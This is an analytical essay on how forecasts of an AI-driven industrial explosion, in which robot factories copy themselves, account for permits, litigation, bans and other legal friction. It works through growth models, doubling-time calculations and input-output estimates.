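# How industrial explosion forecasts treat regulation and legal friction

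## What an industrial explosion is and where the law could slow it

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, compounding growth in physical production that could begin once robots and factories can make more robots and factories without human labour. Forecasters who write about it assume that artificial intelligence will one day do all the work that people do, including manual work. Given that assumption, some calculate that physical output could double in about a year, compared with decades today.

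Factories, mines and power stations also need permission, and the people who grant it work at their own pace. Legal friction is any way the law slows production, whether through waiting for permission, litigation, compliance costs, limits on approvals or prohibition. Forecasts of an industrial explosion treat this friction in very different ways, and many do not account for it.

### The loop

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The machines only need to copy themselves as a group, spread over many sites, that can mine the ore, smelt the metal, make the parts, assemble the robots and build the next factory and its power plant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, defines an industrial explosion as "a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of society's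 industrial expansion". Under that definition, a self-copying industry that the law held to today's pace would not count as an explosion.

A shortage of workers prevents the loop today. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a country that built many more factories would have nobody to staff them, so it has little reason to build them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, would change this because factories could then make workers too. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

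*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from the technical series behind Binder's essay, models the loop as a single robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the sector has capital *K*, can copy itself at rate *g*, and receives yearly investment *I* from the ordinary economy, its capital grows by *gK* + *I* each year. At first nearly all the growth comes from *I*, but *gK* eventually becomes much larger, so the long-run growth rate is *g* however small the outside investment was.

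Capital growing continuously at an annual rate *g* doubles every 0.693/*g* years, because it multiplies by *e*^(*gt*) over *t* years and this factor reaches 2 when *gt* equals 0.693. At a rate of 0.69 a year, capital doubles about every year, and at half that rate it doubles about every two years.

Economists often quote yearly percentages instead of continuous rates. Something that doubles in a year has grown by 100 per cent, but its continuous rate is only 0.69 because the growth compounds within the year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, sets its threshold for "explosive" at 30 per cent a year for world output, which is a continuous rate of 0.26 and a doubling time of a little over two and a half years. Legal friction could therefore more than double a one-year doubling time, and growth could still count as explosive.

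### One factory and its permits

Suppose a company in a rich country wants to build a factory where robots make more robots. After buying land, it needs the local authority's permission to build a factory there, and environmental permits for what the plant will release into the air and water. The wait for these approvals is permit time, which is separate from construction time. It ties up relatively little money, because the company has paid for the land and the designs but not yet for building materials. A company that expects the wait can also apply for permits for its next site while it builds on this one.

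Lawsuits are harder to plan for. Neighbours may challenge the permit in court, and a judge may halt the work when the building is half finished. The timing matters, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), because builders commit capital gradually. Capital on a building site produces nothing until the work is finished, but in a six-month project the average item waits only about three months. A halt midway through adds its full length to the wait of everything already on site.

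The next stage is construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, though most factories take one to two years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives 6 to 9 months for the fastest Chinese factories, 10 to 12 months for typical ones, and more than two years in most Western countries. These figures don't show how much of the gap between China and the West is due to law, because suppliers, wages and recent experience building factories also differ.

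The finished building needs electricity, so the company applies to the network operator. The operator studies whether its lines can carry the load and may have to build a substation or a new line, for which it needs its own permits. The company's wait for a connection can therefore include the operator's wait for permits. The company usually cannot switch to a faster network, and if it installs its own gas turbines instead, it has to go back to the environmental regulator.

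Machine safety certification often applies to a design rather than a site. Once a regulator or testing body has accepted a model of robot arm, the manufacturer can sell thousands of copies without getting each one approved, but a redesigned arm may have to be certified again. This kind of certification therefore slows an economy only a little if it keeps building the same machines, and more if it improves them every few months.

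Last, the law can restrict the use of robots. In 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission restricted new humanoid and advanced mobile robots made in China. Kabir (2026), the chief executive of an American robotics company, welcomed the decision in *The FCC was right to ban Chinese robots*. He also reports that China runs more than two million industrial robots, about five times the American total. Under such a rule, American buyers can still use robots, but they lose access to a large supplier at the stage when robots are scarce.

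When the factory reaches full output, the company sends some of its robots to build another factory, which needs its own planning permission.

### Five effects on growth

These legal steps affect growth in five ways, and a forecaster who models one of them has not thereby covered the others.

| Effect | Example | Why another effect cannot stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| A later start | A government forbids humanoid robots for three years, then allows them | It moves the whole growth curve later and leaves the doubling time unchanged |
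| A delay on every project | Each new site waits for permits | It returns with every generation of factories, so it lengthens the doubling time |
| A higher cost | The factory must install filters, guards and monitoring equipment | Each factory absorbs more output, even if nobody waits |
| A yearly approval limit | Authorities approve only so many sites a year | It stops growth from compounding, however fast construction becomes |
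| A ban on part of the economy | Robots may not work in mines | Its force depends on whether the loop needs the banned part |

A later start affects the doubling time the least of these, but it can be serious between rival countries. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

A delay and an approval limit feel much the same to a waiting company, but they affect an industry's growth very differently. Suppose an industry has 100 factories and could double every year, reaching 800 after three years. If every permit takes an extra six months but anyone may apply, companies can still begin more projects each year than the year before, and growth compounds at a slower rate. If the authorities approve only 100 factories a year, the industry has 400 after three years. Its first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and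 the third takes four. A planning department with a fixed staff can cause both effects, imposing a delay while applications are few and a limit once they double every year.

In *Rapid Construction Techniques*, Vernon expects permit fees to exceed 10 per cent of the cost of a new home once robot crews have cut the other expenses. This is one blogger's guess, but the direction seems right, because anything automation doesn't make cheaper becomes a larger share of the total. Legal costs also differ in how they affect physical growth. Filters and guards use up metal and machine time, while a fee only moves money to the government and slows growth to the extent that the government spends it on something other than new capital.

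Bans vary most of all in their effects. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives the example of laws that bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals unless a human supervises it. Such laws could hold back total economic output considerably but would barely slow the machine-building loop. Binder argues that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast that loop can run. Bans on robots in mines or on building sites could slow it more. Even then, people who had lost their other jobs could do the work for a while. Binder reckons that if humans must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This reasoning holds for laws that reserve tasks for people, but not for laws that forbid an activity altogether, such as opening a mine, because extra workers would not help.

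### Four ways to treat law in a forecast

The simplest treatment is to leave law out. Forethought mentions regulation once, saying it will affect how quickly AI can take over directing human manual workers, a stage before full automation. Its estimate of the first robot doubling time, on the order of a year, includes no term for permits.

A forecast that leaves law out of its equations still includes some of the law's effects through its data. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses the 2017 input-output table for the United States, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. Those industries operated under the American law of 2017, so the data already include the cost of their filters, guards and compliance services. The data also include part of the cost of delay, as interest on unfinished projects. At a 5 per cent cost of capital, a two-year wait adds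 about 10 per cent to the cost of a factory. An economy that doubles every year loses far more than that by waiting, so a forecaster has to add the difference separately.

A second treatment is to assume that governments waive the rules. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explicitly removes all regulatory and administrative time from its fast scenario and keeps only physical delays, such as the time concrete takes to set. Stating the assumption is better than leaving regulation unmentioned, because a reader who doubts the waiver can see which months to add back. However, one legal requirement remains in the model as an engineering constraint. The same analysis lists aviation certification among the reasons manufacturers could not switch to much cheaper, shorter-lived aircraft.

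Forecasters can also confine fast growth to special zones, where a government suspends or simplifies the ordinary rules. Policy papers discuss similar zones. Brookings' *How Advanced Industrial Zones can help states thrive in the electro-industrial economy* argues that zones can help American states whose industry faces permitting and governance bottlenecks. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes regions where the US federal government would use its powers to speed up permits for AI data centres of at least five gigawatts. Forecasters who assume a zone have fewer legal questions to answer, but they have to specify how much land, power and ore it contains, and what happens when its factories need goods from outside.

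The remaining treatment puts law into the forecast as a quantity, either a delay or a probability. A forecaster can enter a delay in months directly into a growth model, which then gives a longer doubling time. A probability is the chance that law stops the explosion altogether. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses a probability, judging it "unlikely" that regulation of AI training and deployment will block explosive growth, though it concedes that regulation may delay it. That judgment doesn't show how much slower growth would be.

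### Possible growth and predicted growth

How much legal friction matters to a forecast depends on what the forecast is for. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculates the fastest rate at which an economy could grow with given production methods if it reinvested all its output. Permit requirements don't make that figure wrong, just as a speed limit doesn't change a car's top speed. The paper doesn't discuss law because law is outside its scope.

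A prediction that leaves out law in effect predicts that law will make little difference. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a scenario that follows the development of superhuman AI month by month, and it states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". It accounts for institutions in places. In its late 2026, the US Department of Defense is slow to integrate AI because of bureaucracy and its procurement process. *My Takeaways from AI 2027*, a commentary on the scenario, names factory build times and regulations as bottlenecks that sceptical futurists expect to stop AI from changing the economy too quickly. A prediction also has to specify which countries' laws it means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that authoritarian states will grow faster because they are more willing to ignore environmental rules.

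Many works forecast both what could happen and what will happen, and it is easy to miss the step from one to the other. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder then grants that "explosive growth may be possible, but we may choose not to allow it", but argues that regulation will slow deployment without stopping it, because the profits would be enormous and some country would always allow it. The "will" in the essay's title depends on this second argument, which is about how governments behave, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for or against it.

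## Economy-wide growth models that leave regulation outside the equations

To study how AI could affect growth, economists usually use models that describe a whole economy in a few equations. Output depends on capital (machines, buildings and vehicles), labour and technology, and the equations track how each changes over time. Several researchers have used such models to ask whether AI could make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now. The standard equations leave out regulation, and the researchers discuss it, if at all, in the surrounding text.

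### How AI labour makes growth explosive

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains growth through accumulable inputs, which increase when output increases. Capital is accumulable because companies can use output to build more machines. Labour was also accumulable until about 1880, because higher output fed more people. After that, families in richer countries had fewer children, and higher output made people richer instead of more numerous. Capital cannot sustain growth alone. In Davidson's example, if the world keeps handing out laptops, eventually nobody is left to use the additional ones.

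If AI could do any human job, more output could again lead to more labour, because companies could spend that output on more AI systems and robots. Davidson notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that world output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. That is a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth.

The simplest version of the model counts AI workers as capital and holds technology constant:

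*Y* = *AK*

yearly change in *K* = *sY* − *δK*

*Y* is yearly output, *K* is capital including robots and computers, *A* is yearly output per unit of capital, *s* is the share of output that the economy reinvests, and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by *K* gives the growth rate, *g* = *sA* − *δ*. If a dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year, the economy reinvests half its output, and a tenth of its capital wears out each year, then output grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in 1.7 years.

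Rules that require filters or monitoring equipment would lower *A*, because each dollar of capital would produce less. If they lowered it by a fifth, growth would fall to 0.3 and the doubling time would rise to 2.3 years. The threat of a ban could lower *s* by making investors cautious. No term represents permit time, and reinvested output becomes working capital at once. To include the wait, a modeller would have to make today's new capital depend on investment from earlier years. An approval limit would need a different second equation, in which capital grows by no more than a fixed amount each year.

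Growth can also speed up if research improves technology. Copying every factory and worker would double output, and a better design, which all the factories can use at once, would raise it further. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which output rises when capital, including AI workers, grows by 1 per cent. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research spending grows by 1 per cent. They take 0.32 for the second number from research on how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find, so the first has to exceed 0.68.

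Inputs that cannot grow, such as land, reduce the first number. A planning department with a fixed staff is a similar input, but these equations would probably understate its effect. They let extra capital make up for scarce land, as when a company builds upwards, but a company cannot make up for a missing permit by buying more machines.

### Frictions inside the models

Some growth models include obstacles to fast investment, and a few resemble legal friction. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, companies buy AI workers at a fixed price. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if that price is below $150,000 multiplied by *s*^(10/7), where *s* is again the share of output that the economy reinvests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a price of about $15,000 from the cost of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, an economy that reinvests a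 fifth of its output would grow by about 30 per cent a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of a robot body, a large omission for a forecast about factories.

The growth rate in this model is proportional to the price raised to the power −0.7. A rule that doubled the cost of each AI worker, for instance by requiring constant monitoring, would cut a 30 per cent growth rate to about 18 per cent. If these are continuous rates, the doubling time would rise from 2.3 years to about 3.8.

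Erdil and Besiroglu also test a version in which investment takes effect gradually. They report that delays of a few years reduce the predicted growth rate only slightly, and would block explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the economy grew. Their benchmark is China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and peaked at about 15 per cent, so 30 per cent would be only double that peak. This gives some reason to think that waiting for permits would not prevent growth near 30 per cent, but the same wait would slow a faster-growing economy more.

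Epoch AI's simulator, *GATE* (2025), models the path from today's economy to full automation. Investment buys effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of work, which raises output and funds further investment. Output also depends on ordinary capital and on a fixed input such as land.

*GATE* builds its link between computing power and automation on Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff, published in 2023. Both models assume that AI trained with more compute can do more complex tasks. *GATE* also takes the "FLOP gap" from Davidson, which is the number of powers of ten between the training compute at which AI begins to affect the economy noticeably and the training compute at which it can do everything. If the gap is four, each tenfold increase in training compute in GATE automates another quarter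 of the remaining work, so a wider gap makes automation more gradual. The gap measures technical difficulty, so a law that kept AI out of a job for five years after it could do the work would need a separate term.

GATE includes a cost for expanding capital quickly. To add an amount *I* of working capital to an existing stock *K* in a year, the economy has to spend

*I* + *aI*²/(2*K*)

where *a* is a number of years, roughly the time in which the economy could double its capital without serious extra costs. If *a* is one year, an economy that expands its capital by 5 per cent a year pays a surcharge of 2.5 per cent, and one that expands it by 70 per cent pays 35 per cent.

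A modeller could raise *a* to represent difficult permitting, but this would treat the delay as an added cost. In GATE, an investor can always get capital sooner by paying more. A company waiting for an environmental permit can hire better lawyers, but it usually cannot pay to get the permit a year early, and under an approval limit, spending more does not produce another approval.

The surcharge climbs even more steeply for computing hardware. Epoch AI justifies this partly by the time chip factories take to build, often 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. That figure leaves out any wait for permission before construction. GATE also has a hard ceiling on computing power, but it is a physical limit set by how much heat the Earth can shed.

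GATE leaves out permits partly because it calculates the choices of a single imaginary planner who controls all investment and wants people to consume as much as possible over time. This planner needs no approval from any authority and cannot be sued by neighbours. Epoch AI presents the result as a benchmark with minimal market frictions.

GATE users can still add some regulation by capping the size of AI training runs or taxing computing hardware, and then see how much later automation arrives. Epoch AI says it may later add laws that restrict the automation of certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges. These policies cover AI and the jobs it may do, but not permission to build factories. GATE also does not separate manual work from office work, so it has no robots whose spread the law could slow.

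### The case that regulation will not block explosive growth

Davidson lists regulation of AI first among the bottlenecks that the growth models ignore. Others include transporting materials, running physical experiments, and the time people need to adjust to change. He replies that the incentives to remove such bottlenecks would be huge, and that only one country would need to do so. He adds that large economies have already grown at 10 per cent a year, while some businesses and many biological populations grow faster than 30 per cent.

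The claim about one country is plausible if that country can obtain enough energy and materials, though it would take time. A country with 1 per cent of world output that doubled every year would lift world growth above 30 per cent in its seventh year, even if no other country grew. The comparison with businesses is weaker because a company can grow 30 per cent a year by hiring other companies' workers and buying existing buildings, which a whole economy cannot do.

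Davidson thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 per cent growth, but says he spent very little time on the question. He puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 per cent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites this second figure as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but Davidson's figure accounts for the possibility that nobody develops such AI.

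Erdil and Besiroglu examine regulation at more length, as one of nine arguments against explosive growth. They take it seriously because AI currently depends on huge amounts of computing hardware and data. Large data centres are easy for a government to find, and courts could interpret copyright law in ways that deprive developers of training data. Governments might also act because of privacy concerns, disputes over who is liable for an AI's mistakes, or a visible failure that frightened the public. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such rules might be wise. They describe three forms the rules could take:

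- Governments could restrict or tax very large training runs, those above roughly 10^27 arithmetic operations.
- They could forbid AI from doing certain work without human supervision.
- They could use intellectual property law to keep data from developers.

They respond that the rules would have to last for decades and cover most of the world. Governments that saw AI as a matter of national security would not trust each other to hold back, and holding back would mean giving up an enormous increase in output. Enforcement would also become harder. Estimates for image-recognition software suggest that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, and hardware is getting cheaper too. The human brain shows that human-level performance needs no more energy or data than one person uses. If training AI ever took that little, a government would need unprecedented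 surveillance to stop people from building it.

For these reasons, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control is imperfect and has not stopped proliferation. Their historical example is England, which from the 1780s banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s.

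"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" rates regulation as "unlikely" to block explosive growth, a term from the likelihood scale in its appendix. It gives the same rating to the objections that land or energy will run short, that automation will be slow, and that AI will be too unreliable to deploy, so the rating doesn't show whether Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation a bigger threat than a shortage of land. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

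This argument is reasonable for AI software, but much of it doesn't carry over to factories. Algorithms can get cheap enough to hide, while a steelworks is visible from the road and needs a grid connection, so a government can enforce planning law without watching everybody. The English example is similarly limited, because it shows that a country could not keep its machines from spreading abroad, but the bans did not restrict building mills in England. A nuclear plant is arguably a better comparison for a robot factory, because both are large fixed installations that local residents can oppose.

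The paper's abstract lists "the intensity of regulatory responses to AI" first among the uncertainties that rule out high confidence. According to the paper, weak or local rules would only postpone the growth, while strict rules that most countries kept for decades could prevent it. History is little help in judging which outcome is more likely, because few earlier technologies could have raised output tenfold.

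### Work that the law reserves for people

Growth models can represent rules that reserve some jobs for people more easily than they can represent other regulation. An economy needs many tasks, and if more of one cannot make up for less of another, the slowest task limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the limiting tasks weak links. In their model, total output stays limited even if the output of 99 per cent of tasks is unlimited.

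Suppose a company makes 1,000 robots a year with 100 workers. Ten equally important tasks go into each robot, and ten people work on each task. One task is safety inspection, which the law requires a human to do. AI then takes over the other nine and can do them without limit. The ten inspectors can still approve only 1,000 robots a year, so output does not rise.

The usual reply is that the other 90 workers are now free to become inspectors. With 100 inspectors, the company can make 10,000 robots a year. If production doubles every year, it reaches this limit after a little over three years. After that, production can grow only as fast as the company finds more inspectors or the inspectors get faster. Binder's estimate of 20-fold growth when people keep one task in 20 follows the same reasoning.

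In most industries, more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero when no substitution is possible, and below 1 when a shortage of one task limits output however much of the others is done. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, if people keep a share *f* of the tasks, automating the rest can multiply output by up to (1/*f*)^(1/(1−*σ*)), provided the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. If they don't move, the limit is (1/*f*)^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)). The limits below assume that one task in ten is reserved for people.

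| Elasticity of substitution | Limit if workers stay out of the reserved task | Limit if freed workers move to it | Years to the higher limit at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 1/3 | 3 times | 32 times | 5.0 |
| 1/2 | 10 times | 100 times | 6.6 |

Growth would slow as output approached the limit, so the last column gives the shortest possible times.

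The reply is therefore strong but temporary, and it depends on people moving between jobs. GATE lets workers switch tasks either instantly, which is the default, or never, and neither is realistic for a regulated profession. The law often requires inspectors, electricians or doctors to hold licences that take months or years to earn, so a rule that reserves a task for people may also limit how fast people can take it up.

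Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87, which would put most economies at or beyond the bottom row of the table. But those estimates measure how easily American companies substitute capital for labour. When a law forbids a company to sell any robot without an inspector's signature, extra steel or software cannot replace the signature, so the top row is more accurate.

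The arithmetic also depends on how much work people keep, which nobody knows. Erdil and Besiroglu find it quite plausible that AI being too unreliable for a quarter of all tasks would block explosive growth, if the elasticity is about one-third. Under their formula, output could then increase only eightfold. If that took more than about eight years, growth would average less than 30 per cent a year. A law that required human supervision of the same tasks would have the same effect.

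Davidson considers a model in which explosive growth is prevented by a single essential task that nobody can automate, such as care work, which people may want a human to do. He replies that companies might reorganise production to do without such a task. That reply works for tasks that exist because of custom or habit, but a company cannot lawfully reorganise production to skip a mandatory inspection.

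Jones and Tonetti estimate how much weak links have mattered. They use American data to measure past automation and then simulate the future, including the automation of research. In the simulation, growth accelerates slowly for at least 75 years. Output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They mark the draft as very preliminary and warn that the numbers could change, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated.

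In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and long-run growth falls to the slow rate at which people become more productive. They don't say why the tasks stay with people, but a permanent law would have the same effect. In another simulation, automation is eventually complete and growth becomes explosive. The two simulations look very similar for the first 75 years. If their estimates are right, a law that reserved a few tasks for people would make little difference this century, because companies would still be automating other work.

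A law that stopped companies from automating any new tasks would reduce growth much more. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost nearly all their productivity growth up to 2023, even though their existing machines would have kept improving.

These results conflict with forecasts of explosive growth mainly because the starting assumptions differ. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to spread in roughly the way it has before, while Davidson asks what would happen once AI could do essentially everything. Laws that reserve tasks for humans matter much more in Davidson's case, because they could be one of the last limits left.

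### What a one-year permit would do

None of these models gives the doubling time that would result if every new factory had to wait a year for permits. The simplest equation has no term for the wait. GATE includes a cost for rapid expansion, but nothing shows how much extra cost would be equivalent to a compulsory one-year wait. Erdil and Besiroglu's version with gradual investment comes closest, but it applies one delay to the whole economy and tests it against a growth threshold of 30 per cent. All of the models also combine offices, houses and steelworks into a single stock of capital, although these buildings need different permits and only some of them help to make more machines.

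The models are better evidence about whether explosive growth is possible than about how fast it would be under actual regulation. If AI can do nearly all work cheaply, and investment becomes usable capital without long delays, standard equations produce growth of 30 per cent a year or more under a wide range of assumptions. Estimating a doubling time under a particular country's permit rules would require separate figures for each industry, including what it buys from other industries and how long its projects wait for approval.

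## Calculations of how fast factories could copy themselves

Forecasters can also start from factories and estimate how long today's industrial equipment would take to produce an equal amount of equipment. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made a rough estimate for Forethought in 2025, and Binder published a far more detailed one in 2026. Both estimates give a doubling time of about a year and include no extra time for permits.

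### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar put most weight on a calculation that divides the value of a factory by the value it adds each year, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion a year, all of it as new factories, the stock of factories doubles in a year. If it adds $500 million a year, doubling takes two years.

American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so this method gives a little over two years. Forethought prints both figures in billions, which must be a mistake. Binder counts about $27 trillion of privately owned equipment and structures in the United States, and $5.4 billion would be one five-thousandth of that, far less than manufacturers own. The mistake doesn't change the ratio of capital to value added.

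Dividing one figure by the other assumes that the new factories produce nothing until the two years are up. If they started producing immediately, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and would double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also wore out each year, the doubling time would be 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then consider factors the ratio leaves out. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious ones faster, so Davidson and Hadshar treat construction time as a small correction. The ratio also leaves out wages, which make up roughly half the cost of producing equipment. They expect running factories around the clock to more than offset the cost of the robots that replace workers. Finally, they suggest that highly capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of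 two to four. This adjustment accounts for almost all of the reduction from two years to one.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and they assume that AI direction would make each hour twice as productive, so the robot would produce about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

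A five-month doubling time is too short, because the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If the owner now spreads a factory's cost over ten years, doubling the number of factories every year would require a charge ten times as large, and doubling it every two years would require one five times as large. A robot would earn $480,000 in two years, nearly enough to cover a fivefold increase in its entire cost, of which the factory is only a part. Building faster would also raise costs, because builders now take one to two years to finish a factory and would have to do it in weeks.

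These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then bring it back to about a year or less by assuming that half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do almost for free. They present their work as a rough research note, which gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

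### Where Forethought mentions regulation

Forethought mentions regulation only once, saying that the speed at which AI takes over directing manual workers "will depend on human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction would raise physical output about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run companies and a twofold gain from people moving into manual jobs. They don't reduce any of these numbers to allow for regulation.

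Davidson and Hadshar expect full automation of physical work "absent human bottlenecks", and add that such bottlenecks "might cause us to move more slowly" than the fastest speed that technology allows. But they calculate the doubling time from capital values, value added, wages, robot prices and building times, so their answer would be the same whether permits took a day or ten years.

The omission matters more as growth speeds up. Based on how fast costs have fallen with experience in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take 18 months in total, and the three after that take nine months. In less than six years, the doubling time would be down to about three weeks. A planning authority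 that spent a month on each application would then take longer to decide than the robots took to double, and growing experience in making robots would give it no reason to decide faster.

### A two-industry economy

Forethought's ratio covers only manufacturing. Factories also need ore, electricity and buildings. The mines, power stations and construction companies that supply these need equipment of their own. Binder includes these suppliers by using input-output tables, which have a column for each industry. The column for car making gives the dollar value of the steel, electricity and other goods that go into each dollar's worth of cars. Binder adds figures for how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out.

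To illustrate the calculation, suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and machines do all the work.

- To make $100 of machines a year, a factory needs $70 of machines on its floor and uses up $40 of steel.
- To make $100 of steel a year, a steelworks needs $200 of machines, so the $40 of steel requires $80 of machines.

Altogether, it takes $150 of machines to make $100 of new machines a year. If nothing wore out and the economy reinvested everything, its stock of machines would grow at 100/150, or 0.67 a year, and double in about a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, $15 of the new ones just replace those. The remaining $85 gives a growth rate of 0.57 and a doubling time of 1.2 years.

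That rate of 0.57 is the economy's self-reproduction rate, the fastest growth these recipes allow. The economy can grow this fast only if it has $80 of machines in steelworks for every $70 in machine factories.

Suppose a clean-air law requires filters, and a steelworks needs $250 of machines instead of $200 to make the same steel. The economy then needs $170 of machines to make $100 of new ones. Its growth rate falls to 0.49 and its doubling time rises to 1.4 years. The law applies only to steelworks, but it also slows machine factories because they use steel. A statistician who surveyed the steelworks afterwards would record the filters as ordinary equipment. A law that instead made every steelworks wait a year for a permit would not change any of the numbers in the recipes.

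With many industries, the recipes become tables of numbers, and the growth rate *g* is the solution of one equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, *A* gives the goods it uses up, *D* the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings it needs. Output has to cover all three uses, and none is left for people to consume. A theorem about matrices shows that a solution exists in which every industry grows at the same rate, and that no other mix of industries can sustain faster growth.

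### Results for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder applies this equation to 398 American industries. He adds a robot industry and a computing industry to replace human labour. Each $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees, and a data centre supplies its intelligence. Binder keeps all other production methods as they were in 2017.

The table gives continuous growth rates per year. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

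| Assumption added | Growth rate at today's operating hours | Growth rate with plants running round the clock | Doubling time round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Companies pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mines and oil fields need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New capital takes time to build and install | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
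| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder assumes an average building time of six months for structures and one month for equipment. He bases these figures on how long construction, transport and installation take, and doesn't add time for getting permission. In the last row, people consume a little under half of output and the economy reinvests the rest.

The close agreement with Forethought is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work for the series, suggested the factory-value method to Davidson and Hadshar, and Davidson commented on Binder's project. Both estimates also rely on official US statistics.

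These results raise some legal questions, including whether plants and building sites may operate round the clock, though Binder doesn't present them as legal questions. The figures for manufacturing come from a Census Bureau survey that measures how much plants could produce in an emergency, with all limits on hours and scheduling removed. Binder makes a similar adjustment for building sites, which now operate about 40 hours a week. Noise rules often forbid construction at night, so building sites in a city that kept those rules would stay closer to today's hours. In the fourth row, the doubling time is 1.5 years at today's hours, compared with 1.2 years round the clock. Law probably explains only a small part of that gap, since most plants that close at night do so for lack of orders or staff.

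Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Coal is plentiful, but he considers burning it on that scale catastrophic for the climate, so he also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity from nuclear power or from solar panels and batteries. At the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar, and the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.4 or 1.5. These figures assume that companies pay for robots and computing, and they leave out building lags. A law that banned fossil fuels would add at least six months to each doubling in this model. The 0.70 in the third row allows for a more expensive energy supply, but not for the whole cost of such a switch.

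The mix of industries would change as well. In the fastest-growing economy, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Shops and offices shrink or disappear. A country's average permit time would be a poor guide to delays in this economy, because so much of the new building would be smelters, heavy workshops and the power stations that supply them.

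### Zero regulatory time

Binder relaxes the assumption of fixed production methods in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. His central estimate is a self-reproduction rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Delays matter more at this speed, so he replaces the two average lags with separate figures for each industry. His fast scenario, which sets regulatory time to zero, also assumes that builders work day and night and complete each physical step at the fastest speed yet demonstrated.

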